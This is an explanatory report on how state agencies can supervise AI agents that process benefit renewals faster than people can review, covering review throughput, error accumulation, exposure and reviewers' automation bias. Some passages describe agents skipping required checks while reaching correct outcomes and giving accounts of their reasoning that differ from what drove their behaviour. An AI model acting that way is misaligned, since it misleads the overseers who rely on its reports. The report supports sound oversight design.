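# Supervising AI agents in state government that act faster than people can review

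## What AI agents do in state agencies, and what human review has meant there

State agencies in the United States decide who receives food assistance, unemployment insurance and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). They also issue licences and handle complaints. Caseworkers have made most of these decisions one at a time, and other people have checked a small share of them afterwards. Since 2023, many agencies have added generative AI, software that produces text or computer code on request, mainly to draft documents and answer questions. A few have begun to use AI agents, which can take a case through several steps faster than any team of reviewers could check them. An agency that uses agents therefore has to decide which steps a person will see, how soon, and how much power that person will have to change the result.

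### One renewal in eight steps

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using other software, without a person directing each step. To see what that adds to older tools, take an invented agency, the example agency, whose agent handles 6,000 benefit renewals in an eight-hour day, or 750 an hour. The agency employs 30 reviewers, who each spend 12 minutes on a case for 6.5 hours a day. Every renewal has eight steps:

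1. Intake: the agent opens the renewal form and checks that it is complete.
2. Identity: it matches the household to the existing record.
3. Documents: it reads pay stubs, rent receipts and similar papers.
4. Data match: it compares the household's statements with wage and other government records.
5. Income: it calculates monthly income.
6. Eligibility: it applies the programme's rules and works out the benefit.
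7. Decision: it records that the benefit continues, changes or ends.
8. Notice and payment: it sends the letter and instructs the payment system.

Together these form a decision chain, the ordered steps an agent takes on one case, each relying on the results of earlier ones. If the agent mistakes a fortnightly pay stub for a weekly one at step 3, the income at step 5 will be twice the true figure. The agent may then apply the rules correctly in steps 6 to 8 and end the benefit. A reviewer who looks only at step 7 will find nothing wrong. Ending the benefit is an adverse action, meaning any decision to deny, reduce, suspend or end a benefit, licence or payment.

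A chatbot would answer the household's questions about the form without changing the record. A risk score, used around step 6, would estimate how likely the case is to contain an error, and a person would still have to act on it. A fixed-rule eligibility system does the arithmetic in steps 5 and 6 using rules that programmers wrote, and it may also decide the case. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) count 48 states that could decide a Medicaid application in real time by May 2024, 28 of them mostly by automation. Machines were therefore deciding cases well before agents arrived. Agents are new in that they interpret untidy documents and choose their own next step, such as querying another database or asking the household for another document.

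The differences matter for supervision because they change what a reviewer can inspect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It separates types only where a technical difference changes what people can do, for instance whether a citizen can contest a decision. Of the influential research papers it examined, 31% used one kind of system to motivate the work and then studied another. News reports and vendors' announcements about state projects use the word "agent" at least as loosely, so it is safer to ask what each system does to a case.

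### How people have reviewed casework until now

The review cycle is the time between an action and the point when a person has examined it and can act on what they found. For human casework, it has ranged from days to years.

Supervisor sign-off is the quickest form of human review. In many offices, a supervisor or senior colleague reads new workers' cases, or unusual ones, before money goes out, which usually takes days. This is prior approval, meaning a person must agree before a step takes effect. The delay matters little when the work is already slow. An unemployment claim takes two to three weeks from filing to first payment if all goes well, according to Ho and colleagues, and federal rules give states 30 days to deliver food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP).

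For quality control, the US Department of Labor draws between 60 and 100 of a state's unemployment determinations at random each quarter and scores each out of 100, taking off points for thin fact-finding, misapplied law or poor written reasons. A determination fails below 95, and a state needs 75% of its sample to pass. From 2010 to 2019, states reached that level only 52% of the time. A sample of this size can measure an agency's performance, but it will almost never reveal an error in a particular household's case, since at the example agency's pace, 100 cases a quarter would be about one in 3,800.

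Audits tend to come later still. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a machine-learning model it had built with Google on unemployment claims that were held up by an eligibility question. The model either lifted the hold, which released the benefit, or left the claim for a person. It lifted 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021. The state's Legislative Audit Bureau reviewed that fiscal year and found weekly projected error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%, and no adequate procedure for monitoring accuracy after the initial tests. Ho and colleagues caution that those rates are not readily comparable with the federal quality measure. The audit came after the model's six months of use, so its findings could correct only later systems.

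An administrative law judge reviews an unemployment decision only if a worker or employer appeals it, and the hearing often takes place months after the decision. People who do not understand the decision letter, or who were paid too much, seldom appeal, so errors in their cases can go undetected for years. In April 2026, Kansas was sending letters that demanded repayment of $67.4 million in unemployment benefits (Smith, 2026, *Kansas sends letters telling people to repay $67.4M in unemployment benefits*). A new computer system had helped staff find 8,526 overpayments going back to January 2019. Nearly half of the recipients owed more than $5,000.

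Samples and audits resemble supervision by exception, in which an agent proceeds by default and people look only at cases or patterns that are flagged or sampled. The one large difference is that under the old arrangement, a caseworker had normally read the file before anyone sampled it. When an agent has done all eight steps, the quality reviewer is the first person to read the file, and nobody reads an unsampled file unless the household complains.

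### The five phases, and how far states have come

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which represents the heads of state technology offices, expects states to move gradually toward using AI agents. Its *Beyond Generation* (March 2026) sets out five phases.

| Phase | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive generative AI | Drafts, summarises, answers common questions, writes code | Do the work and make the decisions |
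| 2. Context-aware generative AI | Keeps track of a conversation, draws on the agency's own documents | Still operate the process |
| 3. Task-level automation | Files a help ticket, pre-fills a form, routes a document for approval | Review or approve |
| 4. Multi-step workflows | Follows a case over time and across systems, from intake to decision | Oversee, handle exceptions, hold final authority |
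| 5. Proactive agents | Starts work unasked, such as moving staff time when a backlog threatens | No role specified |

NASCIO places the tipping point into agentic AI at the third phase. The transition from the third phase to the fourth, where the example agency sits, is harder for supervision because people stop approving each action and start waiting for exceptions. NASCIO also points out that a tool's responsibilities may grow while the tool stays the same. If so, there may be no purchase or launch date to prompt anyone to redesign the review.

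Eight states told NASCIO that they already had some agentic tools in production. That count is weak evidence, because a program that files help-desk tickets could qualify under NASCIO's scheme, and Amy Glasscock, who wrote the report, declined to name the eight states to a reporter for StateScoop's *State governments are starting to pursue agentic AI*. The article called such uses rare. Generative AI is far more common, with 90% of states reporting in NASCIO's 2025 survey that they had started pilots. Rules are also common, with 88% reporting policies, security requirements or similar guardrails and 84% keeping an inventory of uses. But StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (November 2026) described a newer NASCIO survey in which many state AI officers lacked staff, funding and authority.

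### What the systems in use do to a case

A system flags a case when it marks it for a person's attention, drafts when it writes something a person may adopt, and routes a case when it sends it onward. It decides a case if an outcome takes effect without anyone examining the case. Most of the systems that states have disclosed do not decide cases.

**Flagging.** Michigan has the most detailed public record. Its Department of Health and Human Services uses a tool called MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed indicators, to read SNAP cases before payment and flag discrepancies. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The tool had read 17,500 cases in three months,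 or about 270 each working day. That is a large gain for Michigan but less than a twentieth of the example agency's volume.

The evidence of benefit is weaker than the volume of reads suggests. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that Knezek cited more than $150,000 in potential payment errors from about 1,500 reads, or roughly $100 a read. Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, gives the same sum alongside all 17,500 reads, which would be less than $9 a read. In both accounts the errors are only potential, and officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case, so outsiders cannot tell how much staff time goes to false alarms or how many correct payments they delay. The department insists that eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision, which matters in a state whose earlier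 unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people.

Nevada scores its SNAP determinations each month for likelihood of error, so that staff can start with those most likely to be wrong. SAS (2026), the vendor, reports that the scoring found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months, though it has a commercial interest in that figure. West Virginia has bought the same product and, according to Blake, expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. In Washington, the head of the social services department proposed a SNAP pilot in October 2026 and told TVW, the state's public affairs broadcaster, that the AI would pick out cases for people to review and would not determine eligibility. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a machine-learning contractor, but Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families*,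 found the legislature's five-sentence instruction unclear on whether the software would flag cases or decide them.

**Drafting.** Utah's unemployment office has an assistant that questions claimants and then gives adjudicators a summary, a timeline and relevant law. Its supplier, Novatio, took nine weeks to get it from concept to production (Novatio 2026). The assistant is closer to an agent than a risk score is, because it gathers the facts a person will rely on. An adjudicator who reads only the summary will also miss whatever the questions missed. Nevada has planned a tool that reads transcripts of unemployment appeals and recommends a ruling. It would reportedly cut the work from several hours to five minutes, and a human referee would review each recommendation. In a 2025 pilot, Virginia used an agentic tool to scan state regulations for conflicts and redundancy and suggest simpler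 wording. The tool did not handle individual cases. By March 2026, the new governor's administration had not said whether it would continue the pilot.

**Routing.** The Texas Department of Transportation is testing an agent inside its complaint system to improve how it assigns cases, balances workloads and resolves issues. Connecticut has an example closer to the renewal above. In 2021 it introduced a rule-following bot that sorted SNAP renewals into "change" and "no change" and prepared them for eligibility workers. Where the bot found no need for review, workers did not have to verify its work. The average time to a decision still went up, and officials suspected that poorly trained workers distrusted the bot and redid its work.

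**Deciding.** Wisconsin's model could release a benefit but never refuse one. Kansas may do something similar. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), citing another outlet, reports that machines handle "auto-adjudication" of unemployment claims while staff keep the cases that need judgment. StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) mentions only chatbots, transcription and coding help. The two articles also differ tenfold on how many calls the department used to receive in a day. "Auto-adjudication" could well mean fixed rules that approve claims when the layoff is undisputed, so Kansas is poor evidence of an agent deciding claims. Outside benefits, Utah is running a pilot on prescription renewals. Alaska has considered letting an agent complete multi-step transactions in its resident portal. That agent would act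 for the applicant, and the state would still have to judge the application.

As of early December 2026, no public account describes an AI agent at a state agency that completes all eight steps of a benefit renewal on its own. The example agency is a projection that combines parts that already exist separately.

### Why states want the speed

State agencies were short of staff before they turned to AI agents. In 2023, twenty states met the 30-day SNAP deadline less than 80% of the time. Alaska met it 39% of the time. It had 142 adjudicators, and officials thought they needed nearly 200. Hiring takes time to help, because new unemployment adjudicators typically train for six to eight weeks and take experienced colleagues away from casework while they do. Ho and colleagues note that some tasks took two to five times as long after California hired in a hurry early in the pandemic. The workload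 will also grow in 2027, when SNAP and Medicaid bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

SNAP payment errors will also start to cost states money. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, ends full federal funding of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, a state's share will depend on its payment error rate. A state with a rate below 6% will pay nothing. The share rises to 5% of benefits at an error rate of 6%, 10% at 8%, and 15% at 10%. *Kansas lowers food assistance error rate but still may face federal penalties* (Chilson, 2026) reports that Kansas cut its rate from 9.13% to 7.8% but may still owe about $20.6 million. The bill would have been about twice that at the old rate. Based on fiscal 2025 figures, 35 states could have to pay. Congress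 gave the states with the highest error rates up to two more years, which CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* calls unfair to the more accurate states.

The rule rewards states for a low payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefit dollars but leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. The federal government measures wrongful denials separately. In 2023 it found that 45% of SNAP denials were wrong or procedurally faulty, including those with inadequate notice, and states pay no penalty for a high rate of such denials. A state could therefore tune an agent to avoid overpayments, refuse more eligible households, and see its official error rate fall.

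The national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, and nearly all of it came from casework that people did with conventional software. Most of the errors were unintentional, and some began with mistakes by the households themselves. An agent does not have to be perfect to improve on that record. But the rate measures dollars, so it does not mean that one case in ten was wrong. An agency that wants to know whether its agent is more accurate than its caseworkers will have to score both on the same kind of cases, including wrongful denials.

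## Measuring whether human review can keep up

An agency also needs to know how much of the agent's work people can review, and it can find out before launch. Staff list the steps in the decision chain, mark those that change a record or reach a person outside the agency, count the cases the agent completes in an hour, and then time real reviews. They mark the steps before timing the reviews because the marked steps determine which papers and screens a reviewer has to open.

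### Counting steps, cases and minutes

At the example agency, the first two tasks produce this list:

| Step | Changes a record? | Reaches a person outside? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | No | Only if the agent asks for a missing page |
| 2. Identity | Yes, it attaches the form to a household's file | No |
| 3. Documents | No | Only if the agent asks for another document |
| 4. Data match | No | No, though it queries other agencies' databases |
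| 5. Income | Yes, it saves the monthly figure | No |
| 6. Eligibility | Yes, it saves the benefit amount | No |
| 7. Decision | Yes | No |
| 8. Notice and payment | Yes | Yes, the household gets a letter and its payment may change |

The household feels the effect at step 8. Steps 2, 5 and 6 save values that later steps rely on, so a reviewer who skips them accepts most of the case unchecked. Step 3 changes nothing in the record and is easy to leave out of a review, but the misread pay stub described earlier entered the case at that step. A timed review should therefore start with the household's documents and work forward.

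The system's logs show how many cases the agent completes each hour, and the busiest hour matters as much as the average. At 750 cases an hour, the agent completes one every 4.8 seconds. It completes another 150 in the 12 minutes a reviewer spends on one case.

To measure review time, an agency needs to time ordinary staff on ordinary cases, including the awkward ones. Published timings are rare. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) relays figures from one state where experienced caseworkers double-checked SNAP decisions before payment. They took under five minutes when they looked only at income, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. A colleague had already worked through those files, and someone reading a file for the first time has more to do, so 12 minutes is plausible for the example agency. A real agency would have to measure its own review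 time.

| Minutes per review | Cases per reviewer per day | Cases 30 reviewers cover | Reviewers needed for all 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 2,340 (39%) | 77 |
| 7.5 | 52 | 1,560 (26%) | 116 |
| 12 | 32 | 960 (16%) | 188 |

If reviewers check only income, they can cover more than twice as many cases, but nobody looks at the identity match or the letter. Thirty people could read every case only if each review took less than two minutes.

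Even the 16% is too high, because it leaves no time for correcting errors. In the process Chohlas-Wood describes, the reviewer sends a faulty case back to the caseworker who decided it. When an agent decided the case, there is no such caseworker, so the reviewers must correct it themselves or the agency must pay other staff to do so. If one reviewed case in 13 needed half an hour of correction and the reviewers did that work, they would review about 820 cases a day instead of 960.

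### When every case waits for approval

If the agency requires prior approval for all renewals and leaves the agent at full speed, the agent finishes 6,000 cases on the first day, the reviewers clear 960, and 5,040 wait. After five working days, the queue holds 25,200 cases, which is 26 days of work for the whole team. The delay is already serious by the end of the fourth day, when a case joining the queue will wait 21 working days, about as long as the 30-day SNAP deadline for new applicants.

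The agency could hire more reviewers, stop reading every case, or slow the agent to 960 cases a day, which would give up most of its speed. Not reading every case is also the usual advice for human casework. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* describes reviewing all cases before payment as neither feasible nor sustainable, and recommends that states concentrate on the parts of a case that most often go wrong.

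The arithmetic above also leaves out the extra work that people stuck in a queue tend to create. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, studied the Missouri call centre where SNAP applicants had to complete a required interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and many rang again because they had no other way to get the benefit. The standard staffing formula assumes that callers who hang up won't call back, so it recommends too few staff. Nearly half of the state's denials were procedural, meaning that the applicant had missed a step such as the interview but may still have qualified. A judge found that the system violated due process.

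Households that hear nothing about their renewals will probably phone or send their documents again, and the staff who deal with them may be the same people the agency needs for reviews. A backlog could therefore slow reviews further, though nobody has measured how much this happens with unapproved renewals. An agency that plans for only just enough reviewers to handle the expected renewals is likely to fall behind.

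### How errors accumulate along the chain

Suppose each of the eight steps is right 99% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance that all eight are right is then 0.99^8, or about 92.3%. The other 7.7% of cases, about 460 a day, contain at least one error. If the 30 reviewers pick their 960 cases at random, they will review about 74 of the faulty cases, and about 390 will go unreviewed. How many of the 74 they notice depends on their catch rate, the share of the faulty cases they review in which they detect an error.

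Small changes in the accuracy of each step greatly change the number of faulty cases. If each step were right 98% of the time, nearly 900 cases a day would contain an error, compared with about 48 at 99.9%. To keep faulty cases down to 1%, each step would have to be right about 99.87% of the time.

Not all of these errors lead to a seriously wrong payment. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* gives the example of a caseworker who fails to update a disability payment for the annual cost-of-living rise. The resulting SNAP benefit would be off by only $10 to $20, too little to count in the official error rate, whose threshold was $56 in fiscal 2024. Alongside the total, an agency should record which errors change the outcome and by how much.

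Errors in real casework often share a cause. For example, a blurred scan may cause errors in the document reading, the data match and the income figure in the same case. The number of faulty cases a day could range from 60, if all the step errors fell in the same 1% of cases, to 480, if no two fell in the same case. The estimate of 460, which assumes that errors are independent, is therefore close to the maximum for steps that are each 99% accurate, and an agency can treat it as a cautious planning figure.

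The estimate is far less conservative for sudden faults. Suppose a large employer changes the layout of its pay stubs, and the agent begins to read fortnightly pay as weekly for the 3% of households with someone who works there. Those households' income figures are now all wrong in the same direction. Last month's 99% step accuracy doesn't reflect the fault, because accuracy for this group dropped to almost nothing overnight. The fault adds up to 180 wrong cases a day.

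Checking only an agent's final result can miss mistakes, even when the result is correct. An agent may skip the wage check and still reach the right benefit because the household's income had not changed. A reviewer who saw only the result would pass the case, and if the agent skipped the check again for a household whose income had changed, that household would get the wrong amount. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and points out that the main tests of agents measure whether the agent reached the correct end state but usually don't report how it got there.

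Asking the agent to explain itself is a weak remedy. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a model's account of its reasoning may differ from what produced its behaviour. A reviewer learns more by comparing the recorded income with the pay stub than by reading the agent's summary of it. The comparison takes longer, and the timed review has to include it.

### Exposure

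Exposure, the number of people affected by a fault before it is detected and stopped, is the product of three quantities:

exposure = cases per hour × share of cases affected × hours until someone stops the agent

The pay-stub fault affects 750 × 0.03, or 22.5, people an hour. If the agency stops the agent after five eight-hour days, the fault will have affected 900 people, and after a full quarter of 65 working days, 11,700. These figures count one person per case, so the true numbers will be higher where a benefit supports a family. A single caseworker who handled seven renewals a day and made the same mistake would affect about one household a week. A mistaken policy memo sent to every caseworker would affect closer to as many people as the agent, but the caseworkers would still apply it at human speed.

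The number of people affected keeps rising until the agent stops, which can be well after someone first notices a problem. At 22.5 people an hour, a two-hour meeting about whether to switch it off would add 45. An agency can also work backwards from the largest number it is prepared to accept. At the same rate, a limit of 100 people leaves less than four and a half hours to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the agent. Even careful reviewers cannot meet that limit if their review cycle takes several days.

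Having spare reviewers does not guarantee early detection either. If the 30 reviewers choose cases at random and read them the same day, they will see about 29 cases with the pay-stub fault on the first day, or roughly one each. Each reviewer may fix the case and blame a bad scan, so the fault could continue all week. Someone has to compare the reviewers' corrections, preferably several times a day. Ways to do this with sampling and automatic stops are covered later.

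The formula counts the people affected but doesn't account for how seriously each was affected. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as mostly benign with a few catastrophic ones, which makes an average misleading. The example agency should calculate exposure separately for adverse actions, since 900 letters with a misspelt name and 900 ended benefits would otherwise give the same figure.

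### What tests of agents have found

The 99% used above is an assumption. The published test closest to benefits work comes from hospital administration. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 135 tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval or appealing a refused claim, in working imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system. The tasks averaged about 13 separately scored parts (1,698 in total), and an agent passed a task only if it got every part right. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of the tasks. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got the most parts right, 82.8%, but completed only about 27% of the tasks.

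If errors were independent, an agent that gets 82.8% of parts right would complete a 13-part task about 9% of the time. The actual completion rate was 27%, which suggests that errors cluster in the harder tasks, although variation in task length explains some of the difference. An agency therefore has to count correct cases directly, because a high score on individual parts is a poor guide to whole cases and multiplying those scores can also mislead.

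The pattern of failures would matter in a renewal. The Claude agent retrieved information correctly 96.5% of the time but completed final actions, such as submitting a form or choosing how to settle a claim, correctly only 70.7% of the time. Agents often failed to record a detail they would need later, and they rarely went back for it. Training may fix some of this. Bedi and colleagues trained a smaller open model on 100 of the tasks, and its success rate on the 35 held-back tasks rose by 23 percentage points to 40%. The test systems were simplified, with no login checks or changing screens. Newer models have since replaced both of the leading ones, so agents may now do better than these scores.

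Newer models may still be erratic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including successors to the two above. They ran each task five times, using one set of general research tasks and one set of airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, while reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the research tasks.

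One measure used by Rabanser and colleagues is whether an agent gets the same result each time. If *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Low consistency means that two households with identical papers could get different decisions, and that passing a test case once is weak evidence that the agent will pass it again. An agency running its own trial should put each case through the agent several times and reword the instructions in some runs, because Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to rewording.

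In the same research, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer-service test, which is discouraging for software that will calculate benefits. The newer models' average confidence had moved closer to their average accuracy, but on the research tasks, their confidence in each answer had not become clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An agency that supervises by exception, sending people only the cases in which the agent reports low confidence, may therefore miss many errors.

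None of this measures benefit renewals. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on tests for agents and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use, which include realistic tasks, steps linked in a process, and reporting of both cost and fairness. Only 1.9% of the papers reported any measure of fairness. The language model they used to sort the papers agreed poorly with human readers about which tests had linked steps. But the model was more lenient than the readers on that point, so the finding that no test met every criterion is probably sound. An agency will have to build its own test from closed cases for which experienced staff have established the correct outcome.

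### Why "usually succeeds" is a weak standard

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter because models fail more often at longer tasks.

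Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute's worth of work. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% of tasks of about 52 seconds. Real agents will not follow this curve exactly, and METR's tasks are mostly software work. Still, a headline about hour-long tasks is of very little help in judging whether an agent can be trusted with a 12-minute renewal.

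The 80% standard would allow 1,200 failed renewals a day at the example agency, but its reviewers can read only 960 cases. They could not keep up even if a perfect filter sent them only the failures. A 90% standard would allow 600 failures a day. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

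### Whether faster agents free reviewers' time

Supporters of agents can fairly reply that these measures include the review work agents create but leave out the work they take over. If an agent handles a renewal, the caseworker who would have done it could review cases instead.

If the number of renewals stays constant, the agency can review every case by using some of the staff time the agent frees. Suppose caseworkers used to spend 45 minutes on each of the 6,000 renewals, or 4,500 hours a day. Reviewing every case takes 1,200 hours, of which the 30 reviewers already supply 195. The agency could cover the remaining 1,005 hours with 22% of the freed time. It would need to keep enough experienced caseworkers to do this, which will be hard if the business case for the agent depended on cutting their jobs.

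Growth in volume can use up the staff time that an agent frees. If a case used to take 45 minutes and a review takes 12, the freed time is enough to review every case until volume reaches 3.75 times its old level. If the agency's caseworkers had handled only 800 renewals a day before the agent arrived, the agent would free 600 hours a day. Together with the existing reviewers' time, that would cover about two-thirds of 6,000 cases. Demand could also grow for reasons outside the agency's control. In their typology of government systems, Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that people may use their own agents to deal with public bodies, which would make it easier to apply and increase the number of requests.

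Once the agent has taken over the casework, making it faster doesn't free any more staff. If its pace doubles to 1,500 cases an hour, each review still takes 12 minutes, so the share of cases reviewers can check falls from 16% to 8%.

Software could also shorten each review. Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI tool that flags specific discrepancies in SNAP cases for reviewers, assuming that checking a flag would take five minutes and an ordinary check of one part of a case would take ten. Among states where both methods got the payment error rate below 6%, choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much in the median state as combining risk scores with flags. The advantage held under many variations, but the speed and accuracy of the flags were assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood leaves open whether AI can find SNAP errors reliably enough. Some errors, such as income from a job the household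 never mentioned, would leave nothing in the file to flag.

The same assumptions give very good results for the example agency. If the tool flags 80% of the 460 or so faulty cases a day, four in five flags are correct, and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors they see, they will correct nearly 300 cases a day. This will take about 39 hours of work, a fifth of their time. Random review would show them only about a quarter as many faulty cases. Around 165 cases a day would still go out wrong. But the result depends on the tool making different mistakes from the agent. If both misread the new pay stubs in the same way, the tool will flag none of those 180 cases a day, and the fault will continue even though the reviewers have time to spare.

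## Judging whether a human supervisor can change the outcome

Supervision is meaningful when the supervisor has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and a test has shown that they do so. Supervisors also need a reason to disagree with the agent, because agreeing is nearly always quicker. Reviewers with enough time will still approve wrong decisions if they see only the agent's summary, or if nobody acts on their corrections.

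Governments often require human oversight without saying what would count as enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having someone click a button. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion. Only seven ask for "meaningful" oversight. None defines it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green doubts that these requirements help much, because in the research he reviews, people often override algorithms when they shouldn't, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers.

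### Five conditions and the signs that one is missing

An agency can look for most of these signs in its own logs and procedures before it runs any test.

| Condition | What a reviewer at the example agency needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The household's documents and the values saved at each step | Reviewers approve cases without opening the pay stubs |
| Time | About 12 minutes a case | Approvals take seconds, or get faster as the queue grows |
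| Competence | Enough knowledge of the rules to work out the case unaided | Quality auditors find errors in cases that reviewers passed |
| Authority | Power to change the result and get the agent stopped | Corrections reach the payment system after the letter has gone out, or managers reverse them |
| Incentive to disagree | Credit for finding errors, and time to correct them | The override rate is near zero, and rejecting a case takes far more work than approving it |

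Showing reviewers more of an agent's work may not help them find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent's work. With a long display of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that measured only reviewers' speed or confidence would not have detected this lack of improvement in accuracy.

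**Time.** Nobody can compare a household's documents with eight steps of work in 40 seconds, so very short approvals are strong evidence that the supervisor lacks a condition needed to change the outcome. Hurrying may also do harm that an error count doesn't show. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 pathology assessments with AI advice, and in 38 of them (about 7%) they dropped a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer. Time pressure didn't change that share, but it made the resulting errors larger. In benefits work, the equivalent would be the same number of wrong payments, with amounts further from the correct ones.

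**Competence.** *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that most people asked to supervise an AI that graded students' tests started grading the tests themselves. Redoing the work used up the time the AI was meant to save, but it is the most direct way to check a result. In a state agency, it takes a caseworker's skills, which can fade when the agent does the casework. Green adds that judging an algorithm's answer can be harder than producing one's own, so an agency shouldn't treat review as a job for its least experienced staff.

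**Authority.** A reviewer may be able to decide a single renewal but have no power over the agent. In the pay-stub example, a reviewer could correct one household's income while the agent went on misreading others. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and accept responsibility when it fails. Reviewers at the example agency would need to know who that person is and be able to reach them during the working day.

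**Incentive to disagree.** Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. This rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A daily target of 32 cases would also discourage disagreement at the example agency, because a reviewer who stops to correct a case would fall behind.

Telling people that accuracy matters is unlikely to stop them from following wrong AI advice. In the second study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made people about 16 points less likely to withhold judgement. Raising the stakes somewhat reduced the advice's effect on people's confidence, but not the loss of accuracy. The conditions of the job may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using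 Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that deference was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their real work, and strong when online workers judged matters they had no stake in and knew nothing about.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so an agency needs evidence from work like its own.

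In the closest experiment, from Los Angeles, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about SNAP. A control group of 31 answered without help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21. Caseworkers who saw the most accurate suggestions (96% to 100% correct) scored 76%, and those who saw the least accurate (53% to 73% correct) still scored 57%.

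Despite these gains, caseworkers did much worse when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong. On easy questions, they were right 75% of the time without a chatbot but only about 30% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, so many gave up an answer they would probably have got right alone. Only four of the questions in this comparison were easy, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions. Caseworkers could hardly tell good chatbots from bad ones, with a correlation of just 0.04 between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it was.

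State reviewers might do better than the caseworkers in the experiment, who covered many programmes and had less SNAP training than state eligibility workers. Gosciak and colleagues also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. More than a third of the caseworkers failed a demanding attention check, but the researchers kept those results in the main analysis because they thought divided attention was closer to normal working conditions.

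Other experiments found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point. The public switched to a decision aid's wrong answer in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes mixed results in the wider research, including cases in which operators caught a machine's mistakes.

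The difference may be due to when people saw the advice. The cadets and the pathology experts gave their own answers before they saw it, while the Los Angeles caseworkers saw the question and the suggestion together. Green cites research in which asking for a preliminary decision improved the results. The example agency could try this by hiding the agent's income figure until the reviewer has entered one. This would lengthen some reviews, so the agency would have to time them again.

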